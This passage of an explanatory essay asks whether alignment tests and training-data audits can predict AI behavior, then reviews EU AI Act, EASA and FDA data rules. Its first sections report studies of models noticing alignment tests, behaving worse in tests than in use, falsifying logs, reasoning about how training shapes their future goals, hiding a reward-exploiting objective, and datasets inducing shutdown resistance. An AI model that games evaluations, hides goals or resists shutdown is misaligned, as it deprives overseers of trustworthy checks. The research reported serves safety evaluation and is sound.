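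### Evidence that models notice tests

Language models sometimes recognize tests. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on a stage of o3's training that aimed to improve capabilities and included no alignment tasks. Over that stage, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests. Reasoning about grading, reward or oversight in general became more common on both kinds of test.

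Such reasoning appears to be much rarer in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of model turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, and in about 0.01% of internal conversations with its coding agent. These samples came from models other than o3, so the rates aren't directly comparable with o3's. Still, a difference this large suggests that alignment tests often contain cues that ordinary requests lack.

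Later training, which included alignment training, had mixed effects. In a test where the model could falsify a log, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test with an impossible coding task, such reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The large improvement in the first test could have come from the model learning to behave well for the intended reasons, or from it no longer writing down its reasoning about oversight. The test scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, and OpenAI is still working on a way to do so.

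A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with their decisions in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed success rates substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use tended to be largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

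These results are reassuring in one respect, since the tests made the models look less safe than they were in use. But a developer can't count on tests always erring in that direction. If a model's score depends on its guess about what the testers want, a model that guesses better could score higher without behaving better in deployment.

Some models also reason about training itself. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, describes a language model that occasionally considers how its present actions will influence future versions of it. For example, it sometimes reasons that a misaligned action could be reinforced and become more likely later. It did this in test environments that mentioned neither training nor future models. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the behavior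 developed from reasoning about reward during reinforcement learning.

In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting what it took to be the developers' goals. A model with other goals could reason the same way. In CoinRun, the two goals agreed in training because of where the designers had put the coin. A model that behaves well in training to keep its goals would create that agreement itself, so a developer couldn't rely on chance variation in the data to reveal the difference.

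The evidence so far falls well short of showing that models do this. Højmark and Newman describe occasional reasoning, not a hidden goal, and OpenAI found that heavy reasoning about oversight accompanied both good and bad behavior. The evidence does show that current models can draw the distinction the argument depends on.

### Tests built from real usage

If test cases look like tests, one remedy is to take them from real use. In Srivastava's terms, a random sample of real use makes $\varepsilon$ equal to $\delta$. If triggers make up half of real use, the chance that ten cases sampled at random include none is 1 in 1,024. Testing on such a sample is the language-model version of having hospital C label a random sample of its own films.

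Developers have begun to use data from real usage this way. OpenAI says it is starting to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured, which requires matching each safety test with production decisions that involve a similar choice. OpenAI also mentions in its March report that developers turn misbehavior they catch in deployment into new tests.

Tests built from caught misbehavior are realistic, but they include only what monitoring detected, not a random sample of misbehavior. The data defect correlation between being in the test set and being a failure that monitoring can detect may therefore be large. A model that improves on these tests may have become safer in general or only in the ways monitoring already covers. To tell which, a developer would have to sample conversations at random, flagged or not, and have people check them closely.

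A recorded case can also lose its realism when developers replay it. If the original task involved sending an email or editing a live database, the test has to simulate the email system or the database, and the simulation may itself be a cue that the model is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison is useful here because it checks whether the test is realistic instead of assuming that realistic material makes it so. But the comparison needs observed behavior from production, so developers can't make it for a model that hasn't been released.

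## Whether inspecting training data predicts behavior

Before releasing a model, its developer can do a data audit, which means inferring something about the model from properties of its datasets. Even an auditor who could read every training example would find it much easier to refute a developer's claims than to predict what the model will do.

If the X-ray company says that its films cover patients of all ages and the auditor finds no infants among them, the claim is false. The auditor might also find that 600 of the 2,000 test films appear in the training data. If the classifier memorized those 600, all 80 of its mistakes came from the other 1,400. Its measured error rate on new films is then 5.7% instead of 4%, and the upper limit for hospitals A and B rises from 6.7% to 9.0%.

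Neither discovery shows how the classifier will behave at hospital C, where it might still read infants' films well. An audit that finds no faults is even less informative, because several rules can fit the same data equally well. Most experiments on predicting behavior from data involve fine-tuning, in which developers continue training a finished language model on a small set of new examples.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

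In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. One control kept the same code and changed only the users' requests, which now gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as testing a security scanner (Giordani, 2025, *Re-Emergent Misalignment*). Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. An auditor who looked only at the code would have found no difference between the two datasets.

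Later work makes the effect look less dependable. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate of misaligned answers in the original study was 20% on eight questions chosen after the fact, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and separately on secure code for comparison. The effect recurred in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models showed it with both random seeds, and those two had more than 200 billion parameters each.

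The training settings also affected misalignment. In one run, a model had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 training steps, with no significant misalignment. Misalignment appeared later, as training continued on the same kind of examples, so reading the examples wouldn't reveal when it would start. For GPT-4o, training on the same data with the learning rate (the size of each weight update) reduced to 3% of its original value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

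*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a study of open models in which training on the control data, which included legitimate reasons, still made the models significantly more misaligned than the original models. Stating a good purpose may therefore reduce the effect without removing it.

Features of training data that an auditor might ignore can matter as much as the content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content, and this reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that when a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, the cause was largely a difference in response length. Forecasting the overall rate of misalignment also isn't enough to predict how a model will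 misbehave. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models on thirteen datasets and found that models with nearly the same rate can misbehave in quite different ways.

### How well readers predict side effects

In late 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on outdated names for birds began to answer as if it were living in the 19th century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, was found after deployment to have made the model more dishonest.

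Ye and colleagues tested whether machine-learning researchers can foresee such effects. They used 64 small datasets, each known to induce at least one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or expressing distress. Each researcher could read all of a dataset's roughly 150 examples before guessing which behavior it would induce. Ye and colleagues excluded four people who failed an attention check, which left 168 guesses from 21 researchers.

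Many datasets induced several behaviors, so a random guess was right 50% of the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and a version of GPT-5.6 was right 86% of the time. These scores overstate how well both could predict behavior, because 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown. Always giving that answer, without reading the datasets, would have scored slightly higher than the researchers did. When only the behavior for which each dataset was selected counted as correct, the researchers were right 21% of the time and GPT-5.6 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

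The AI model was therefore much better at reading the data, but it still missed the main effect in more than four cases out of ten, even though it was given eight possible answers to choose from, which a real auditor would not have. However, the collection deliberately includes datasets with effects that are hard to foresee, so predictions about ordinary training data may be more accurate. The researchers beat chance by 24 points on datasets that three other AI readers had all judged correctly, but by only 5 points on those that all three had missed.

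### Subliminal learning

An auditor who reads about birds can at least see that the names are old. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case where there seems to be nothing to notice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
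2. They discard any response that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student often names cats more frequently than before. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in all eight new tasks it tested, so the effect isn't limited to numbers. That paper also offers a method for detecting and blocking the transfer. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trait passed to a student through an AI judge's scores alone in 17 of 48 experimental designs. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a related trait, such as a liking for a similar color,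 more strongly than the teacher's own, so knowing the teacher's trait may not be enough to predict the student's. Effects that readers can't see in the data would also make deliberate tampering harder to detect.

Number lists that pass a trait to one student model may not pass it to another. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) exchanged number lists between two model families, Qwen and OLMo. OLMo students of a cat-loving Qwen teacher named cats in 1.7% of answers, compared with 1.5% before training. In the other direction, the rate went from 2.0% to 1.2%. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models with different starting weights, training texts, sizes and architectures. Its detailed experiments used small models without instruction training, which may explain the disagreement. If such transfer occurs, an auditor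 cannot rule out the problem by checking that the data came from a model of a different origin.

The two groups also disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on, but it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* still found it with all the weights trained.

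Nief and colleagues' most important result for deployment is that changing one line of the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, switched a learned behavior on or off. They trained a Qwen student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. Under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favorite animals, compared with 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt and 8.9% before training.

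### The auditing game

The best-known evidence for data audits is an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025). They trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and trained it not to reveal this objective. Other teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and several found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed.

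Only one team worked without the data, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to the data. The successful teams also had the trained model, so they could use the data to form a suspicion and then test it on the model. An auditor with only the data could not have checked which suspicions were right.

Investigating a model without its data is also unreliable. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and gave an AI investigator up to ten guesses at each model's behavior. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Models that had learned a behavior from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. The investigator didn't have the training data, so the study doesn't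 measure how much the data would have helped.

### Using the model to read the data

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can reveal features of the data that readers miss. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in these activations that correspond to character traits. To find the vector for "evil", they compared a model's activations when it was instructed to be evil with those when it was instructed to be kind. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can use these vectors to screen training data. They run the examples through the model and flag those whose activations lie far along the vector, since training on them is likely to shift the model's character toward that trait.

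Each vector covers one trait that somebody has thought of, so screening for evil would probably not flag a list of old bird names. Li and colleagues found a further problem with a related technique, which extracts a "misalignment direction" from a model that is already misaligned. In one model family, the directions from training on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but the medical direction was almost unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

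Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast side effects without naming a trait in advance to build the signal. They ran the $n$ training examples through the untrained model and averaged its activations $h_i$ at the end of each example. They then added this average, multiplied by a factor $\alpha$, to the model's activations $a$ while it answered test questions:

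$$\tilde a = a + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n h_i$$

If the altered model names pandas more often, the forecast is that training will also make the model name them more often. The table shows how often one model, Qwen3-14B, named each favorite before and after training on data that appeared unrelated to that favorite.

| Favorite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
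| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

A keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o found nothing in any of the four datasets. The forecasts got the direction right in three cases, but the one for Reagan was far too low and the one for New York was wrong. Wang and colleagues also reported the best result over a range of values for $\alpha$, whereas a developer making a real forecast would have to choose $\alpha$ without knowing the outcome.

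Li and colleagues asked which prompts would bring out misalignment in a model trained on harmful data. They measured how far each prompt lay from the training data in the original model's activations. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after training, and the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates how well distance predicts harm, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best-performing layer of each network. The method also ranks prompts for data already known to cause misalignment, so it doesn't show whether a new dataset will cause any.

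### Data attribution

Data attribution traces a model's behavior back to the training examples responsible for it. Let $f(\theta)$ be some output of a model with weights $\theta$, such as the probability of a harmful answer, and let $\theta_{-i}$ be the weights after retraining without example $i$. The effect of removing that example is $f(\theta_{-i}) - f(\theta)$. Measuring this for each of the company's 10,000 films would require retraining the model 10,000 times.

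Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining:

$$f(\theta_{-i}) - f(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

The two gradients describe how the output and the loss on example $i$ respond to small changes in the weights. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. For a network with a million weights, $H$ has a trillion entries, so methods for language models have to approximate it or avoid using it.

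The accuracy of these estimates is doubtful for large models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a standard test, in which researchers retrain the model on random subsets of the data and check whether the scores predict the results. Repeatedly retraining a language model takes a lot of compute, so researchers also judge attribution methods by whether they help with other tasks, such as selecting good training data (*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, 2026). A method could help with such tasks without identifying the cause of any particular behavior.

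*Under the Influence* (2026) adds that earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not explicitly check whether the high-scoring examples had the relevant property. An example can score highly because it shares some other feature with the test question. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. That would be a serious weakness in an audit that a developer pays for.

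A simpler approach has had clearer successes. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, a language model with public training data. They used a language model to list features of every prompt and response, then looked for prompt features that often accompanied an unwanted kind of response. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with unrequested code. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses came from one coding dataset.

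Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. About 250 of its training examples ask questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response is that he didn't. Murray and colleagues retrained the model to confirm that these examples were the cause. It rejected fewer true facts when they removed some of the examples or added similar questions with true premises. An auditor could have found the examples beforehand, but would have had to guess that the model would learn to reject the form of the question instead of the false claim. Attribution avoids this guess because it starts with a behavior that somebody has already seen in the trained model.

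### Adding the model and the training method

These results suggest that auditors can predict more by examining the data together with the model that will learn from them. Wang and colleagues' comparison supports this directly, since the untrained model gave partly correct forecasts for datasets in which GPT-4o found nothing. Giordani found that a model responds differently to the two insecure-code datasets. The weight changes implied by the two datasets often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions, even though the code was the same. Giordani first subtracted an average, which tends to make any two distinct groups look opposed, but the model did distinguish between the datasets. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that a trait is unlikely to pass to a student if adding the teacher's signal to the student's activations can't induce it.

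The main evidence against the pattern comes from Ye and colleagues, who found 6,575 datasets using one small model and then fine-tuned five others on each. For 72% of the datasets, the behavior became more common in all five models. They conclude that the side effects are largely properties of the data. The evidence is weaker for the effects that are hardest to foresee, since only 53% of the datasets that fooled all three AI readers affected every model. The models were also fairly small, at most 14 billion parameters, and some effects did not recur when the researchers repeated the training.

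Training data sometimes have the effect a reader would expect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and adding more documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

The two sets of findings are compatible if data often have similar effects on many models but people can't see those effects by reading. In that case, the model is useful mainly for examining the data. But a forecast from the data and the model can fail if it leaves out the training method. Learning rate changed the result for GPT-4o, and using LoRA changed it for Nief and colleagues. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found that unsafe behavior learned from unsafe medical advice spread less to home-repair questions when training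 updated only the last three layers than when it updated only the first three.

An auditor who has the data, the model and the training method can train a copy and test it. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on the panda data took 42 minutes on one processor, while Wang and colleagues' forecast took about 7 minutes. Testing the copy on one subject can also help predict its behavior on others. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the rate of unsafe answers in the training subject predicted the rate in other subjects, and that roughly the same line fit this relationship for different models. For models not used to fit it, the line typically accounted for 67% of the variation in unsafe answers and 94% of the variation in flattery.

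But the auditor is then testing a model, and the result depends on the test conditions. Under Qwen's default system prompt, for example, the student of the wolf-loving teacher would have shown no sign of preferring wolves.

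## Laws and certification rules that rely on data representativeness

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes the quality of training data a legal requirement in its own right, even though reading a dataset is a poor way to predict what a model will do. The Act's data rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants and AI in many regulated products. The pneumonia classifier would count as high-risk if the company sold it in Europe, because it is a medical device that needs outside approval. Aviation and medical regulators also ask about data, but they link it more closely to tests of the finished system.

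### The wording of Article 10

The European Commission's text of *Article 10*, which includes amendments from July 2026, applies the same standard to training data, test data and the validation data developers use to compare versions of a model. Paragraph 3 requires all three to be relevant to the system's intended purpose, "sufficiently representative" for it, and as complete and error-free as possible. They must also have "the appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the people on whom the system will be used. Paragraph 4 adds that data must take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioral or functional setting of the intended use, as far as the purpose requires.

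The Act doesn't define "representative", and two of Kruskal and Mosteller's senses fit. The data could cover the population, or it could be a miniature of the population, with groups in the same proportions. The Act lists "complete" as a separate requirement, which suggests that "representative" means more than coverage, presumably the right proportions. But "complete" may mean only that no values are missing, in which case "representative" would have to include coverage. The phrase "appropriate statistical properties" seems closer to the miniature sense, though a test set with a deliberately large share of children could also have the right properties for measuring errors on children.

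The choice can change the reported results. In the earlier example of a hospital where 5% of films show children, a miniature gave an overall error rate of 5.3%, and a coverage sample gave about 17% before reweighting. Both test sets could plausibly satisfy paragraph 3. The article uses the same phrase for training and test data, although variety may matter more in training and random selection in testing. It also allows a combination of data sets to meet the requirement. On a generous reading, a company could count infants in its training data toward compliance even if its test data had none.

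Neither phrase requires random selection, the basis for the error margins in Neyman's method. Paragraph 2 does require developers to manage how they collect data, formulate assumptions about what the data are supposed to represent, and identify gaps that prevent compliance. Records of this work may be more useful to an inspector than the word "representative", because an inspector could learn from them that all the films came from two hospitals that happened to agree to share them.

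Paragraph 4 comes closest to requiring that the training distribution match the deployment distribution, although "take into account" is weaker than "match". The company also largely controls what counts as the deployment. According to an explanatory recital, the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 67*, the intended purpose includes the conditions of use that the company specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The wording of a sales brochure can therefore affect compliance. If the brochure offers the classifier for "chest X-rays", films from two hospitals look inadequate. If the company changes this to "adult chest X-rays from two named scanner models", the same films may be enough. Hospital C benefits from the narrower wording because it learns that its infants and its other scanner fall outside the intended use. But the company has then complied by narrowing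 the intended use, without improving the classifier.

The recital applies the same standards to labels, so an inspector could ask whether radiologists at A and B read films the way European radiologists do. Paragraph 4 lists four kinds of setting but no time period, and neither paragraph limits the age of the data, though an inspector could perhaps object that old films are no longer relevant.

Checking performance for particular groups can require sensitive information, such as ethnicity or illness. The July amendments moved the permission to use this information for detecting bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a, and extended it to organizations that use AI systems, such as hospital C. Organizations may use the information only if other data wouldn't work, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Deletion protects patients, but if the mix of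 patients later changes, somebody may have to collect the same information again.

### Later dates and missing standards

These duties don't apply yet. The amending regulation (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply. It moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, so that parts of the Act's requirements can be limited. The data rules for the pneumonia classifier could therefore still change.

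Systems on the market before those dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Suppose hospital C buys the classifier in 2027 and opens its heart clinic in 2029. The error rate rises from 4% to 9.1%, but the design stays the same, so opening the clinic does not bring the classifier under the rules. The Omnibus makes an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

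Technical standards are supposed to make the Act's general terms precise. If a company follows a harmonized standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, the law presumes that the company meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on October 21, 2026, reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023 and that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS reports that these drafts include work on datasets and bias, and that critics think a smaller drafting group weakens the principle of consensus. By October 2026, only a standard on quality management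 had appeared.

According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*, the draft data standard defines metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. James Davenport, who leads the working group, outlined an earlier draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025), with sections on maintaining and retiring datasets and on the "semantic independence" of test data. Semantic independence might rule out test films that nearly duplicate training films. Davenport also asked for help with measures of bias. The German standards body DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* listing includes a 2026 draft of the separate bias standard, which covers bias from a model's design as well as from its data.

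An agreed metric would make inspections more consistent, but the presumption of conformity is a legal rule, not a statistical inference. Suppose the final standard compared the ages and sexes of patients in the data with those of the intended patients. The company could pass that comparison even if its classifier recognized pneumonia partly by recognizing the hospital. The law would then presume that the data were good enough, but that presumption wouldn't limit the classifier's error rate at hospital C.

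### Accuracy and monitoring

Other articles of the Act cover the system itself, so Article 10 doesn't have to provide all the assurance. Article 9 requires companies to test high-risk systems against thresholds they set in advance. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, perform consistently throughout their lives, and be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment. Companies must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions, and Article 13 requires them to mention foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy.

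The duty of consistent performance comes closest to covering a change in conditions, but it is hard to apply. Errors rise after hospital C opens its heart clinic, which looks inconsistent, but the company could reply that the classifier is as accurate as before on each kind of patient. Article 15 doesn't settle whether performance must be consistent on average or within each group. It also gives no number for "appropriate" accuracy and leaves measurement methods to later work, which the Commission must encourage. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

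The European Commission's text of *Article 72* requires companies to keep collecting and analyzing performance data after they sell a system, to check that it still complies. This duty is the most likely to lead to the detection of a shift that nobody foresaw. Suppose hospital C has a radiologist reread a random 100 films each month and raises an alarm if the classifier got nine or more wrong. While the error rate is 4%, the chance of a false alarm is about 2% a month. If the rate rises to 9.1%, the chance of an alarm is 56% in any one month and 92% within three months. If the hospital takes 10,000 films a year, the classifier makes about 42 more mistakes a month than it did at 4%, until someone acts.

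However, Article 72 doesn't require a random sample or a second reading. The company may rely on data that hospitals provide, and if hospital C passes on only complaints, the company will learn only about mistakes that somebody noticed. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by September 2, 2027, and that guidance may supply the details. The original Act called for a binding template by February 2026.

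### Aviation and the operational design domain

The Act's data rules don't apply directly to aircraft. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had already issued its own guidance in 2024 for machine-learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The guidance is built around the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a component should work. For a camera system that detects runways, the ODD might specify ranges of altitude, distance, visibility and sun angle.

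EASA defines "complete" and "representative", which Article 10 leaves vague. Data are complete if they sufficiently cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), and representative if their key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the data seen in operation. This definition of representativeness is close to the idea of a sample as a miniature of its population.

Listing the conditions makes coverage much easier to check. Suppose the ODD for the runway camera has ten parameters, each divided into five ranges. That makes about 9.8 million combinations, far too many to photograph. But if we take the parameters two at a time, there are only 1,125 combinations of ranges, and an inspector can check that the data include every one. However, the inspector can't detect a parameter that nobody listed. If rain on the lens isn't in the ODD, a dataset with no images taken through a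 wet lens can still count as complete.

EASA also asks applicants to quantify how well the model generalizes, and to have the system monitor whether its inputs are still within the ODD, in both range and distribution. If they aren't, the system can warn users that the guarantee no longer applies. Like the learners that may refuse to classify, this monitoring can't detect when the correct answer for the same input has changed. That may matter less for recognizing runways than for diagnosing patients, since people in different countries rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a runway. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

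Whether engineers can show that data are representative depends on how much they know about the population. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out EASA's research project MLEAP, which studied data completeness and representativeness, generalization and robustness. Its examples included the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu and speech recognition for air traffic control. ACAS Xu takes its advice from a large table indexed by a few quantities, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. If a neural network replaces the table, engineers can compare its output with the table at every entry. No such table exists for how controllers might speak over a noisy radio, so engineers can only compare their recordings with their own description of the population.

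*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by a group with members from aviation, rail and car companies, lists seven main challenges, including data quality and representativeness, robustness, and the difficulty of specifying what a system should do. The group points out that a learned component's behavior depends largely on data rather than on written instructions, as in conventional software. A certifier therefore has more reason to examine the data than in ordinary software certification. The analysis covers only models that finish learning before they enter service. This excludes systems that keep adapting, but the conditions in which the covered models are used can still change.

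### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI-enabled devices before companies can sell them. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asks companies to describe their training and test data, including how well the data represent the intended patients. It also asks for results on independent test data, overall and for subgroups. Principles the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021 contain similar advice. These recommendations are not binding, but they influence what companies submit.

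If the finished device is tested, the reviewer doesn't have to predict its behavior from the training data, but still has to infer its performance on future patients from its performance on the test patients. Test films from ten hospitals not used in training would be much better evidence about hospital C than more films from A and B, though ten hospitals are still too few for a 95% upper limit.

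The FDA also has a procedure for changes that a company can foresee. Under guidance finalized in December 2024, a company can submit a plan for future modifications, such as retraining the classifier for a new type of scanner, along with the tests that the new version must pass. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission. For unforeseen changes, someone first has to notice that performance has fallen. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use.

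| Rules | What someone checks | What they infer | Premise that connects the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Datasets and how the company manages them | The data suit the intended purpose and support good performance | Actual use matches the stated purpose, and the learning method makes good use of the data |
| EU AI Act, Articles 15 and 72 | Declared accuracy and performance in use | The system still complies | The monitored cases resemble the rest, and their labels are correct |
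| EASA guidance | Coverage of the ODD, test results and whether inputs stay in range | The component works throughout the ODD | The ODD includes every condition that affects performance |
| FDA guidance | Results on independent test data, overall and by subgroup | The device works for the intended patients | Future patients, images and correct diagnoses resemble those in the test |

A company can support several of these premises with evidence, but it can't confirm any of them from training data alone. EASA's premise has the advantage that the ODD is written down before the system enters service, so outside experts can look for missing conditions.

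### Early checks and false assurance

Legal duties concerning training data have advantages. An inspector with a list of patients' ages can discover in minutes that a dataset contains no infants, before the company has trained anything, whereas testing at hospital C requires a finished classifier and a willing hospital. The benchmarks also suggest that such gaps matter, since image models did much worse on drawings when their training data contained only natural photographs. If the classifier fails at hospital C, a written record of the company's assumptions can help investigators identify which one was wrong.

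Treating a passed inspection as evidence of good performance can mislead a buyer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the training data pass inspection for 90% of the classifiers that would work at hospital C and 70% of those that would fail there. If the hospital starts with even odds, a pass raises the chance that the classifier will work to 56%, while a failed inspection lowers it to 25%. An inspection that mostly catches obvious gaps tends to follow this pattern, so it is worth doing for the classifiers it rejects.

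Recital 67 allows companies to have their data practices verified by outside firms that offer certified services, so a hospital may well see a certificate that covers only data. Companies may also focus on the characteristics that the inspection covers. Gini and Galvani ran into trouble with averages they hadn't matched, even though they had no inspection to pass. A company that spends its whole budget on matching characteristics may have no money left for labels from hospitals like C.

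The Act never presents Article 10 as sufficient, and its defenders can fairly say that the duties on accuracy and monitoring exist for this reason. This defense is convincing if those duties work, but the guidance on monitoring plans doesn't exist yet, and Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy without setting a number. Inspectors may find it easier to ask for a table of patient characteristics than for a random sample of reread films, and a company's model may then look better tested than it is because the company has the table.

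### Audits of the model itself

For the most capable AI models, some evaluators examine the model and its safeguards directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods involved would detect a higher risk.

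An argument that a model can't carry out a harmful plan under any conditions doesn't depend on the tests resembling its later use, as an argument from representative data does. But the testers must have found the model's true limits, which is difficult if they don't know the best way to bring out its abilities. The argument must also be made again for each more capable model, and it may eventually fail.

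METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. Buyers of AI products in Europe could face a similar problem, because the detailed technical documentation required by the Act is meant for authorities and the bodies that assess products, while customers mainly get the instructions.

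A duty like Article 10 probably could not have answered METR's question. It requires data to suit an intended purpose and setting, but a general-purpose model has many uses, and people disagree about what its training data should represent. Even a perfect sample of ordinary requests might contain no situation in which a misaligned model would act differently from an aligned one.
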